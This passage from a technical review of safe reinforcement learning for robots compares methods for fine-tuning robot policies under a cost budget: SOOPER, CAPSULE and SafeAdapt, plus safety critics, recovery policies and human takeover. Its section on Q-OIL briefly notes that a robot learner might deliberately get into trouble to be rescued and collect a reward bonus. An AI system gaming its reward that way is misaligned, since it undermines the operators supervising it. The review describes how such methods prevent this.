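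A second theorem, on performance, shows that the total regret over N episodes grows more slowly than N if the environment is smooth enough, so the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. ActSafe has no such guarantee for the episodes it spends exploring.

There seems to be a gap in the safety argument when outcomes are random. The switching rule counts costs that have occurred, but not risks the robot took without an accident. Suppose the budget is 0.1 collisions per trip, and cutting a blind corner carries a 9% chance of a collision. The first corner passes the test because 0.09 is below 0.1. If there is no collision, the cost so far is still zero, so the second corner passes too. On a trip with ten such corners, the chance of a collision is 61%, about six times the budget, even though every action passed. The proof compares averages over random outcomes, which doesn't cover a robot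 that takes a new risk each time the last one ends well. The problem would not arise if every action had a single certain outcome. A rule could also avoid it by deducting each action's extra risk from the budget, whether or not an accident follows.

### How SOOPER performed

Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with three other algorithms on five simulated tasks, including walking, steering a robot to a goal among obstacles, and driving a race car. For each task, they used SPiDR, described earlier, to train a cautious policy in a simulation with different physics from the target simulation. All four algorithms started from this policy and continued training in the target simulation. SAILR, like SOOPER, relies on a backup policy. CRPO and Primal-Dual are standard ways to fine-tune under a cost limit and offer no guarantees during learning.

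Only SOOPER stayed within the cost limit on all five tasks. Whenever another algorithm also stayed within it, SOOPER improved on the starting policy about as much or more. These results use the highest cost recorded during training, but each reading is an average over 128 runs, so single runs may have exceeded the limit. In another test, the researchers disturbed every action by up to 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. The starting policies had never experienced such disturbances, but the average cost still stayed within the limit.

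One experiment bears directly on the comparison with learning from scratch. A simulated robot had learned to reach a goal with a radius of 0.3 and now had to reach one half that size. The researchers varied where the learning policy and the fallback came from:

| Learning policy starts from | Fallback | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained policy | Pre-trained policy | Learned fastest |
| Pre-trained policy | Hand-written braking rule | Stayed within the limit but learned more slowly |
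| Random parameters | Pre-trained policy | Had not converged after 200 episodes |
| Random parameters | Hand-written braking rule | Had not converged after 200 episodes |

A good fallback was therefore not enough for an untrained policy to learn in time. The result comes from a single task, but it suggests that pre-training both provides a way to stay safe and gives the learner a useful place to start.

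The hardware test used a fast remote-controlled car that receives commands 60 times a second. The car had to reach a spot behind three tyres without hitting them. Random disturbances and delays in the controls and the position tracking made this difficult. The cautious policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics. Wendl and colleagues repeated the training five times. By the end, the car's reward was about twice that of the cautious policy. Its average cost stayed within the budget throughout.

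In this task, hitting a tyre uses up an amount of the budget equal to the car's kinetic energy at that moment, and leaving the arena uses up 1. A gentle touch uses little of the budget, so a car that stays within it may still have touched the tyres. This measure is sensible for a toy car among tyres, but if the obstacles were people, the budget would have to count every contact.

### Assumption 1: someone knows how smooth the environment is

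The proofs for SOOPER require known limits on how quickly the dynamics, reward and cost change between nearby states and actions. They also require a number B that limits how irregular the dynamics can be relative to the correlations assumed by the Gaussian process. Both determine how wide the margins of error must be.

Researchers in safe Bayesian optimisation have struggled for years to set B. *PACSBO* (2024) notes that too high a value makes the method overcautious, while too low a value may lead to unsafe exploration. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) argues that nobody can currently derive B from what engineers typically know about a system. To its authors' knowledge, every earlier implementation of a SafeOpt-type method had replaced the proven margin with a rule of thumb, usually two standard deviations.

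The proven margin can be much wider. In Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, whose method comes from the same university as SOOPER, the number of standard deviations is

β = B + √(2(I + 1 + ln(m/δ)))

where I is the most that the data could have taught the model, m is the number of quantities it predicts and δ is the accepted probability of failure. With B = 1, I = 10, m = 1 and δ = 1%, β is 6.6. A robot that uses 2 instead takes steps that the theorem does not cover.

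One response is to estimate B from data. *PACSBO* does this, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) adds a safety proof for a method that deliberately overestimates B. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* instead proposes doing without B and relying only on limits on the slope and the noise. But *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* points out that slope limits are about as hard to estimate as B. Any estimate from data has a further weakness for the ramp, because all the data come from level aisles.

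### Assumption 2: the margins of error are right

The guarantee requires the real environment to lie within the margins of error everywhere, in every episode, with high probability. This form of calibration is much stronger than the average accuracy discussed earlier, because a single overconfident prediction in the wrong place can allow a dangerous action. For a Gaussian process, it follows from the smoothness assumptions. SOOPER's experiments instead use an ensemble of neural networks and measure uncertainty by how much their predictions differ. Wendl and colleagues found these estimates reliable in practice, but the proof does not extend to them. The networks may all wrongly predict that the ramp is like an aisle, in which case the ensemble would underestimate the uncertainty there.

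Vignola and colleagues address a different problem, which is that the worst plausible model is too hard to find. Their method draws a number of models at random from those that are plausible and requires the policy to stay within the budget in every one. If one of the sampled models is close to the truth, the policy is also safe in reality. They calculate how many samples make this likely:

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−m(B²/2 + φ)))

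where φ is larger the closer the match has to be. With four state variables, B = 2, φ = 1 and δ = 1%, this comes to about 750,000 models. With eight state variables it exceeds 100 billion. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in simulation and on a real robot, so here too the experiments support a version of the method that the theorem doesn't cover.

### Assumption 3: the fallback is safe enough everywhere

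The assumption about the fallback has two parts. First, from the usual starting states, the fallback must stay within the budget under every model that is plausible at the outset. Second, from every state, its true expected cost must be no higher than that of the best policy that respects the budget. The second part applies even in states where no one has tested the fallback, such as halfway up a wet ramp.

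Wendl and colleagues justify this by citing a large literature on training such cautious policies from logs, demonstrations and simulators. Several of these methods worked in their experiments. In one test, they trained three fallbacks for sim-to-real gaps of different sizes, each cautious enough for its gap. SOOPER stayed within the limit and reached the best performance with all three. Vignola and colleagues make a similar assumption and, like Turchetta and colleagues, regard some prior knowledge as unavoidable. These are good reasons to think that engineers can build a suitable fallback when they know roughly how far reality may differ from the simulator, but they are not evidence about any particular place that both the simulator and the log leave out.

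Suppose the assumption fails because the fallback brakes hard, which works in the aisles but makes the robot slide on a wet ramp. If the margins of error are right, at least one plausible model predicts the slide, so the pessimistic cost of entering the ramp is high and the switching rule keeps the robot off it. The robot is safe but can't take the shortcut, which is why the proof of good performance needs a fallback that is safe from every state. An accident happens if the model is also overconfident and predicts that braking will work on the ramp. The rule then lets the robot drive up and, at the first sign of trouble, switches to the fallback, which makes the robot slide.

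So the doubt about the ramp becomes a doubt about the margins of error. As in the example of the two warehouses, data from the aisles alone cannot rule out that the ramp will tip the robot over. Unless the robot can detect some sign at the foot that the ramp is safe, a correct switching rule will never let it try. The safe region can be enlarged with a guarantee where there are early signs of danger, for instance where wheels slip a little before they slip a lot, or where the worst case fits within the budget.

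### Exploring at the frontier with frozen parameters

In SOOPER the policy changes after every trip. Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Escaping Offline Pessimism* by training an exploratory policy before deployment and then freezing it. Engineers can test the frozen policy for as long as they like, and fine-tuning cannot make it worse in the field. While the policy does its job, it also collects data near the edge of the familiar region, and the engineers use that data for the next round of offline training.

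The method needs a function U(s) that is never lower than the simulator's true error at state s. The engineers choose a target level, U_mid, at which states are unfamiliar enough to be informative but still close enough to known ones for the robot to recover. The reward has two terms, both for movement, because a robot rewarded simply for being at the target level drives to one such spot and parks. The first term rewards movement towards the target level, which means back towards familiar states once the robot has gone past it. The second rewards movement along the level, like following a contour line around a hill, and is strongest when the robot is exactly on it. The second term is needed because moving along the level doesn't change U, so the first term alone would not reward it.

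The theory shows that, in the long run, such a policy balances its task against movement along the frontier. It doesn't limit the number or severity of accidents. It also assumes that the agent can never get permanently stuck. Moldovan and Abbeel's simulated rover ended up in a crater when it explored under that assumption. The experiment was a simulated two-dimensional navigation task, for which Roknilamouki and colleagues specified U by hand. The robot circled the uncertain area without going deep into it and then went on to its goal. On a real robot, someone would have to obtain U from data and set U_mid below the level at which the robot can no longer get back. Both steps require knowledge of the area the robot is supposed to explore.

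### Certifying a set of safe parameters

Fine-tuning on the ramp could also make the robot forget how to drive safely in the aisles. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) prevents this kind of forgetting with a certificate for the network's parameters.

Their method needs a list of the actions in the original task that could lead directly to an unsafe state. It uses this list to find the safe actions in every state where something could go wrong. It then calculates how far each network parameter can move while the network still chooses a safe action in all of those states. These ranges form a box around the original parameters, and every policy inside the box is safe on the original task. During fine-tuning, any ordinary algorithm can update the parameters, and the method moves any that leave the box back to its edge. For example, if the box allows a parameter to range from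 0.75 to 0.85 and an update sets it to 0.90, the method changes it to 0.85.

Anisimov and colleagues tested this in two grid worlds, Poisoned Apple and Frozen Lake (where the agent must avoid holes in the ice). The agents adapted well to new tasks and stayed safe on the old one. Agents trained with a common alternative, which penalises changes to important parameters but doesn't forbid them, could forget the safety rules.

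The certificate is unusually strong because, within its scope, it holds with certainty and requires no model of how the environment responds. But it covers only the old task. It does not cover the ramp, for which there is no list of unsafe actions. SafeAdapt therefore protects the existing safe region but does not enlarge it. The certificate also applies only when the robot takes the action its policy rates highest, and robots usually take some random actions while they learn. For large networks, the calculation becomes imprecise and the certified box becomes small, which may leave little room to learn.

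### Safety margins that widen with uncertainty

Control engineers often keep a machine safe with a barrier function h(s), which is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. The distance to the nearest obstacle is an example. The controller corrects any action that would break the rule

h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) · h(current state)

With α = 0.1, a robot 2 metres from an obstacle must still be at least 1.8 metres away after the next step. It can approach the obstacle more and more slowly but never reach it. The rule requires a model that predicts the next state. *CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) learns this model from logged data before the robot starts, and adds a margin that grows with the model's uncertainty. If the margin is two standard deviations and the standard deviation is 0.05 metres, the predicted distance must be at least 1.9 metres.

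If the real next state always lies within the margin and a suitable action always exists, the robot stays in the safe set. When no action satisfies the rule, the method allows a violation of size ε at a high penalty. The guarantee then weakens to h ≥ −ε/α. With α = 0.1, a repeated violation of 0.05 metres could take the robot half a metre past the boundary. In simulated tests, CAPSULE reduced violations significantly compared with other methods while earning similar rewards.

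CAPSULE's measure of uncertainty is a weakness outside the known region. CAPSULE trains several models and averages both their predictions and their estimates of random noise. The margin depends only on the averaged noise, so disagreement between the models does not affect it. Suppose the models predict distances between 1.2 and 2.6 metres after a move on the ramp, with an average of 1.9, and each estimates the noise at 0.05. The action passes, although at least one model predicts a serious breach of the rule. A margin that included the disagreement would stop the robot here, but not where all the models are wrong in the same way.

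| Method | What it guarantees | Main conditions | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActSafe | With high probability, expected cost within the budget in every episode, and a final policy close to the best reachable one | A starting set of safe policies, known smoothness, correct margins of error | Simulated tasks |
| SOOPER | According to its theorem, the same budget in every episode, and an average loss of reward that shrinks towards zero | As for ActSafe, with a fallback that is safe enough from every state; random outcomes seem to need a stricter switching rule | Five simulated tasks and a race car |
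| Frozen frontier policy | A long-run balance between the task and exploration, with no limit on accidents | A known upper limit on the simulator's error, and no permanent traps | One simulated navigation task |
| SafeAdapt | The policy's preferred actions stay safe on the old task after every update | A complete list of unsafe actions in the old task, and no random actions | Two grid worlds |
| CAPSULE | The robot stays in the safe set, or within a stated distance of it | Real outcomes within the model's margin of error, and small violations at most | Simulated tasks |

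## Learned safety estimates, recovery policies and human intervention

The guarantees above depend on known smoothness and reliable margins of error, which engineers seldom have for a robot that steers by camera. Another approach is to learn from recorded failures which actions are dangerous. During fine-tuning, the robot avoids those actions, switches to a recovery policy or leaves the decision to a person. No proof covers situations outside the training data, so the evidence for these methods is mainly counts of failures.

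### Training a safety critic

It is easy to see when a legged robot has fallen, but hard to list every state from which it is bound to fall. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) introduced SQRL, an early method that relies on detecting failures rather than specifying unsafe states in advance. The robot first practises an easier task where failures are tolerable, for example in a simulator or at low speed, and trains a safety critic alongside its policy. It then fine-tunes on a harder task while the critic restricts which actions it can take.

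The critic learns by bootstrapping, with failures in place of rewards:

Q_safe(s, a) = 1 if s is a failure, and otherwise γ_safe · E[Q_safe(s′, a′)]

The factor γ_safe makes distant failures count for less. If an action leads to a certain failure k steps later, its score is γ_safe to the power of k. SQRL's default settings are a γ_safe of 0.7 and a rejection threshold of 0.1, so an action that leads to a certain fall six steps later scores 0.12 and is rejected, while one that leads to a fall seven steps later scores 0.08 and is allowed. If the warehouse robot chooses ten actions a second and drives at 2 metres per second towards the end of the dead-end aisle, a critic with these settings would reject driving on only within the last 1.2 metres, but the robot needs 2 metres to stop. With a γ_safe of 0.95, a certain crash 20 steps ahead would give a score of 0.36, so the critic would reject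 driving on when the robot is still 4 metres from the end and has room to stop.

The score also depends on what the robot does after the action. Early in training the policy is nearly random, so even a careful action is often soon followed by a fall. A critic trained on all this experience would reject almost every action, so Srinivasan and colleagues train it mainly on recent runs in which it already restricts the policy. During pre-training, the robot favours actions that score just below the threshold, because these show most clearly where safe behaviour ends.

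During fine-tuning, the policy proposes several actions at each step. The method discards those that score above the threshold and picks one of the rest according to the probabilities the policy assigns them. If every action scores above the threshold, the robot takes the one with the lowest score. In the experiments, these fallback actions typically steadied the robot but earned little further reward.

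Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on three simulated tasks. A four-legged robot that had learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second had to speed up to 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time during fine-tuning, and about three times as often without the critic. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the failure rate was 1%. A threshold of 0.05 made the agent go the long way round, while 0.2 let it cross the bridge. When a robot hand had to turn a cube, the policy with the critic dropped it the fewest times, but the policy without the critic ended up better at the task.

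All the policies in these comparisons had the same kind of pre-training, so the results measure what a critic adds but not how a pre-trained policy compares with an untrained one. *FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2025) makes that second comparison. Its method learns a world model, a network that predicts the next state, the reward and the cost of an action from camera images. On five simulated tasks with obstacles, the pre-trained policy earned more reward after 100,000 steps of fine-tuning than an untrained one did after a million steps. Its cost was also lower on four of the five tasks.

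These figures were measured at particular moments, so they don't give the total number of accidents. On one task, the fine-tuned policy's cost per episode rose from 1.5 to 3.4 within 20,000 steps before dropping to 0.3. The pre-trained policy had also learned from 600 recorded episodes, a third of which came from a policy that ignored safety. Recording those episodes meant letting collisions happen, which is harmless in a simulator but would be expensive in a warehouse.

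### Where the failures come from

Training only on safe episodes did not avoid this when Cao and colleagues tried it on one of their tasks. The world model predicted zero cost everywhere, and the policy earned high rewards while frequently hitting obstacles. When the data contained only unsafe episodes, the model predicted danger nearly everywhere, and the agent became too cautious to do the task. Adding episodes of random behaviour reduced both problems. A warehouse log from excellent drivers would therefore be a poor basis for a safety critic, though a good one for imitation.

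Srinivasan and colleagues suggest collecting failures in simulation, on slow robots or with a person present, or using existing records, such as those of car accidents. The failures have to resemble the ones that fine-tuning would cause. A critic trained on a log full of scraped shelves learns about tight corners but not about tipping over on a slope.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that SQRL keeps the discounted probability of failure below the threshold throughout fine-tuning, assuming that the critic is accurate and that the pre-training data cover every state and action the robot meets later. The second assumption excludes the ramp, where the robot would need the critic most. The paper lists unfamiliar inputs to the critic as a subject for further work.

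### Judging actions the critic has rarely seen

The problem can arise even in a familiar place, because a critic may know the place but not the action. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, studied it on a robot arm that has to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling them. Their safety critic works with a world model's compressed description of the camera images, which is why they call it a latent safety filter. People label each recorded image as a failure or not. From these labels, a network learns a margin ℓ(s), which is positive in safe states and negative after a failure. Leaving the discount aside, the critic estimates

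Q(s, a) = min{ℓ(s), highest value of Q(s′, a′) over all next actions a′}

This is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it takes action a and then does its best to stay safe. In the dead-end aisle, the margin is the distance to the wall. When the robot is 3 metres from the wall and moving at 2 metres per second, it needs 2 metres to stop, so the value of braking is 1 metre.

Nakamura and colleagues found two faults in earlier filters of this kind. The first comes from labelling images as either safe or failed. A network trained on these labels learns a margin that stays high until the sweets are about to spill and then drops abruptly. Nearly all actions therefore look equally safe until it is too late to choose between them.

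The second fault is that the critic is trained on data from a safety policy that learns only to avoid failures and might never grasp the bag. The critic learns how safe that policy's cautious movements are, but during operation it has to evaluate the task policy's movements, which rarely appear in its training data.

The paper has a remedy for each. To smooth the margin, training penalises steep changes between safe and failed examples, which needs no extra labels. In a simulated driving task, this reduced the largest jump in the margin by 86%. To improve the critic, half of its training data come from the task policy and half from the safety policy. The filter then samples thousands of actions and picks the one closest to the task policy's choice that satisfies

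Q(s, a) ≥ α · Q(s, safest action)

With α = 0.9, for example, an action must keep at least 90% of the best margin still available. Earlier filters let the task policy act freely until the margin became too small, then switched to the safety policy.

On the real arm, the task policy had learned from both safe and unsafe demonstrations. Without a filter, it lifted the bag safely in 38% of 60 trials and spilled the sweets in the rest. A switching filter prevented every spill, but the arm left the bag on the table in 62% of trials, so the success rate was still 38%. The new filter also prevented every spill and raised the success rate to 80%. With the abrupt margin, the success rate was again 38%. To test the effect of the mixed training data, the researchers had the arm carry out a fixed, unsafe lift. The filter whose critic was trained without task movements made erratic corrections, and the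 sweets spilled in 20% of trials.

These results show that much of the error comes from the choice of training data, which engineers can correct. But the remedy assumes that the task policy is available beforehand and does not change. In fine-tuning it changes with every update, so the critic would need fresh examples of the new policy's actions, including any that end badly. The critic also learned from recorded spills, and no such recordings exist for the ramp. Nakamura and colleagues recommend adding a measure of uncertainty, partly because the filter can push the arm into positions from which the task policy can no longer finish the task.

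### Recovery policies

When a critic rejects an action, the robot needs an alternative. SQRL takes another action from the same policy, which may not produce a safer one. A recovery policy is a second policy trained specifically to get away from danger. It has the same role as SOOPER's fallback, but the switch to it depends on a learned prediction of failure that doesn't account for the worst plausible model.

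*Failure-Aware RL* uses this approach for failures that a person would have to put right, such as broken glass or a ball that has rolled out of reach. Before fine-tuning, it needs demonstrations of the task, of escapes from near-failures and of failures themselves. The first two kinds train the task policy and the recovery policy. A world model learns from the task and failure demonstrations to predict the next H steps and the failure cost c of each. Before every action, the method adds up

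predicted cost = c_t + γc_{t+1} + … + γ^H c_{t+H}

The task policy acts if the sum is within a threshold. Otherwise, the recovery policy takes over. Only the task policy changes during fine-tuning. The researchers froze the recovery policy because they had too little failure data to keep improving it safely.

In simulation, the method had 43.6% fewer episodes with a failure than ordinary fine-tuning from the same starting point. Replacing either the critic or the recovery policy made the results worse. The simpler critic in the table has the same form as SQRL's, and the planner uses the world model to search for a safe action instead of relying on a trained recovery policy.

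| Simulated task | Full method | With a simpler safety critic | With a planner instead of the recovery policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push an object within a boundary | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Kick a ball within a boundary | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Push a fragile object past a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Push an object around a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

Each entry is the average number of episodes with a failure over a million steps of fine-tuning. Even the best version failed in hundreds or thousands of episodes, so a large percentage reduction can still leave far too many failures for a real robot.

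On a real Franka arm, the team fine-tuned for 50 episodes on each of three tasks: pushing a fragile object past a wall, pushing an object around a moving obstacle, and kicking a ball across uneven turf. The number of failed steps fell by 73.1% on average compared with ordinary fine-tuning, though one failure that lasts several steps may count several times. The final reward was slightly lower than with ordinary fine-tuning on the first task and higher on the other two. For each task, people spent 30 to 60 minutes on the demonstrations, and they used part of that time to steer the arm into the failures they expected.

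The size of such a reduction depends on both parts of the method. If the world model recognises a share d of the dangerous moments, and the recovery policy succeeds in a share r of those, the share of failures that remains is

1 − d · r

If the model detects 86% of dangerous moments (d = 0.86) and the recovery policy succeeds 85% of the time (r = 0.85), 27% of the failures remain, which is about what the arm achieved. If the model detects only 30% of dangerous moments on the ramp, because its training data contain no skids there, and the recovery policy succeeds half the time, 85% of the failures remain. The formula leaves out any failures that unnecessary switches cause.

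*Failure-Aware RL* also argues that recovery improves the reward, assuming that safe actions earn more on average than risky ones. This assumption is plausible when every collision ruins an attempt, but it is false for overtaking before a blind corner, which saves time on nearly every trip.

### Choosing between the old and the new policy

Cao and colleagues use the pre-trained policy itself as a source of safer actions. FOSP builds on Policy Expansion, described earlier, in which a frozen policy and a learning one both propose actions. It scores each proposal by its expected reward minus its expected cost, each divided by the highest possible value. It then chooses at random, with

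P(first action) = e^(score₁/τ) / (e^(score₁/τ) + e^(score₂/τ))

where τ, the temperature, sets how much the scores matter. There is no threshold, so a dangerous proposal becomes less likely but never impossible. Taken literally, the paper's listed temperature of 10 would make the choice almost a coin toss. If both terms lie between 0 and 1, the scores differ by at most 2, and the better action has at most a 55% chance. The software may scale the values differently.

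FOSP was tested on a Franka arm that had to touch a target without hitting obstacles. The policy was pre-trained on recorded data, then fine-tuned for about 40 attempts in each of three new scenes. Each entry gives the percentage of successes / collisions in 20 tests.

| New scene | Before fine-tuning | During fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles of a new shape | 40 / 50 | 45 / 40 | 65 / 20 |
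| Target of a new shape | 30 / 50 | 35 / 45 | 60 / 30 |
| More obstacles | 20 / 60 | 40 / 40 | 50 / 20 |

Fine-tuning reduced collisions from the start, so in these scenes it was safer to fine-tune the policy than to leave it unchanged. Still, the arm hit something in about 40% of tests during fine-tuning and about 25% afterwards. Collision rates this high are acceptable around blocks on a table but not around people.

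The method also depends on recognising danger by sight. In one simulated test, the task stayed the same but the appearance of the hazards and goals changed completely, and the agent struggled to tell them apart. Cao and colleagues expect that swapping the colours of obstacles and targets would make the real arm fail too.

### A person as the fallback

Many projects that fine-tune large robot models rely on a person to prevent accidents. In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance*, a 2026 study of mobile robots, one trained operator watched every run and took over when a failure was imminent but still avoidable. For example, the operator would step in if the gripper started to open while it was out of line with the plate.

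The operator therefore has to judge which states the robot can still recover from. If the warehouse operator takes one second to react, a robot moving at 2 metres per second covers 2 metres in that time and another 2 while it brakes, so the operator has to start reacting while it is still at least 4 metres from the wall. On the ramp, a loaded robot might tip over in less than a second, so an emergency stop would help only if the operator pressed it before anything looked wrong.

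A human takeover can also make a robot hand jump abruptly if its pose doesn't match the operator's, according to evidence cited in *ROVE* (2026). *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026) therefore blends the operator's input with the policy's commands. The operator can take over almost completely after a serious error or make a small correction while the policy stays in charge.

Researchers usually measure the labour by the share of time steps under human control. In the study of mobile robots, this share was about 15 to 20% early in training and at most 3% near the end. *Q-OIL* (2026) compares a new method of learning from corrections with an older one. While a robot learned a bag-assembly task, people took over 17 times with the new method and 36 times with the older one, and they controlled 18.1% of steps instead of 25.2%. On a coffee-pouring task, they controlled 10.7% of steps with the new method and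 23.8% with the older one.

This measure leaves out the time the operator spends watching. An operator who controls the robot for 10% of an hour steers for 6 minutes, but must pay enough attention during the other 54 to take over in time. A robot that rarely fails is also harder to supervise, because long uneventful stretches make it easy to miss the moment when the operator needs to intervene.

Software can do some of the intervening. *UniIntervene++* (2026) learns when to let the policy act, when to correct its path and when to use a program written for the task. Across five real tasks, success averaged 89.67%, and a person was in control 0.77% of the time, or about 28 seconds per hour. On a task with rings, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate without help rose from zero to 88%. This greatly reduces human labour, but the robot still needs a program that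 can already do much of the task, and nobody has one for the ramp.

An alarm that called a person only when necessary would also save time, but *EqC* (2026) points out that detectors of unfamiliar scenes prompt takeovers even when the policy could have coped. Even a correct alarm may not help, because recovery is the bottleneck according to *Body and Soul* (2026), which cites an experiment where a detector predicted failures early but none of four kinds of intervention reliably improved success.

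### What a correction teaches

*OopsieRecover* (2026) divides a correction into the steps just before the operator takes over, which show what was going wrong, and the operator's own steps, which show a better way to continue from there. Ordinary demonstrations seldom include states where something is already going wrong.

Imitating operators' corrections is the simplest way to use them, but operators are more precise about some things than others. *BEE* (2026) measures where their corrections agree. If every operator lowers a plug at the same angle but at different speeds, the policy must stay close to that angle but can search for a better speed. On three real tasks and one simulated task, the method succeeded 91.2% of the time on average, compared with 57.5% for the better of two other methods given the same amount of online data. It also needed the fewest interventions on every real task.

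*Q-OIL* adds a bonus to the operator's actions during a takeover, which raises their value. In ordinary bootstrapping, the bonus would spread to earlier states, including those in which the robot was making its mistake, and the robot might learn to get into trouble in order to be rescued. To prevent this, the method computes its training targets with a separate critic that excludes the bonus.

Corrections can also help without changing the policy. *PreferenceFlow* (2026) pairs each correction with what the robot would have done in the same state, and trains a network to favor the correction. The network then guides a frozen policy. On four precise insertion tasks with a real arm, the success rate rose from 69% to 90.5%.

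When an operator intervenes early enough to prevent a failure, that failure is missing from the training data for the safety critics described above. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) measured this effect. In simulation, failed attempts ran to the time limit, and about 65% of the recorded frames came after the failure began. On the real robot, where the operator stopped failing attempts, only 9 to 14% did, or about two seconds per attempt. With equally few attempts, one type of detector reached a median AUROC of 0.86 to 1.00 in simulation but only 0.70 and 0.60 on two real tasks. The researchers attribute the difference to how little of each failure the recordings contain.

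*PACER* (2026) takes the opposite approach with a robot that dismantles computers. The robot finishes each attempt on its own, and if it fails or falls just short of success, a person corrects it from wherever it ended up. The recorded data therefore include both the failure and the recovery. This method suits failures that someone can undo, such as a slipped memory module, but is unsuitable when the failure could be a collision with a person.

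### Practising only the weak steps

Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pretraining to Proficiency*, reduce the supervision by limiting what the robot practises. Their method, PARTS, keeps a pre-trained vision-language-action model frozen and adds small corrections only where it tends to fail. If a task has N steps and the model completes step i with probability p_i, the chance of completing them all is about

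p₁ · p₂ · … · p_N

If the three steps of a task succeed with probabilities of 0.95, 0.5 and 0.95, the robot completes the whole task 45% of the time. Raising the second probability to 0.9 would increase this to 81%, whereas perfecting the other two steps would increase it only to 50%.

People identify the weak steps and, for each one, specify where an attempt may begin, what counts as success, and which movements learning may change and by how much. AI coding agents turn these specifications into programs that start each attempt, judge the result and, where possible, reset the scene. When the robot sorted LEGO bricks, for example, learning could change only how far a gripper opened, while the frozen model moved the arms. After 17 minutes of practice, the share of bricks sorted in time rose from 54% to 82%.

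When a Franka arm had to move a cable from one router to another, 29 minutes of practice raised its success from 10 of 20 attempts to 19 of 20. Another method, which updates the whole model, succeeded in 4 of 20 after the same amount of practice, so it had lost some of what the model could already do. Su and colleagues ran this second method without the human corrections it normally uses.

Nobody corrected the robot while it practiced with PARTS, but people checked the automatic judgments of whether an earbud was properly in its case. They also reset the scene when the robot could not, for instance after an earbud fell on the floor. The practice times exclude these resets and the pauses for training. Su and colleagues report success and practice time but no count of collisions or damage.

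Narrow limits on the corrections probably still help with safety. A network that controls only the gripper opening can drop a brick, but it cannot swing the arm into someone. In the warehouse, engineers could let the corrections change the robot's speed by up to 0.2 metres per second in one slow stretch of the aisle and leave the steering to the frozen policy. The robot would then get faster in that stretch without trying the ramp.

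### What each method needs and what it misses

| Method | Needed before fine-tuning | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Safety critic (SQRL) | A place where failures are tolerable, and a way to recognise them | Dangers missing from pre-training, or too many steps ahead |
| Latent safety filter | Images labelled safe or failed, a world model, and data from the task policy | New actions that the policy learns later |
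| Recovery policy (*Failure-Aware RL*) | Demonstrations of the task, of escapes and of failures | Failures that the model doesn't predict or the recovery policy can't avert |
| Choice between old and new policy (FOSP) | Safe, unsafe and failed recordings | Hazards that look unfamiliar, and cases where both proposals are dangerous |
| Human takeover | An operator who knows when the robot can still recover | Failures faster than the operator's reaction, or hidden from view |
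| Bounded corrections (PARTS) | A competent policy, known weak steps, and tests of success | Harm that the frozen policy causes, or that the success test ignores |

Engineers can combine these methods, but the benefit depends on whether the methods miss different dangers. Suppose a safety critic and a human operator each miss 30% of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, only 9% get past both. If the operator watches the same camera picture the critic uses, and the oil on the floor doesn't show up in it, both could miss the same 30%. An operator who stands beside the aisle and can hear the wheels slip would add more protection than a second critic trained on the same images.
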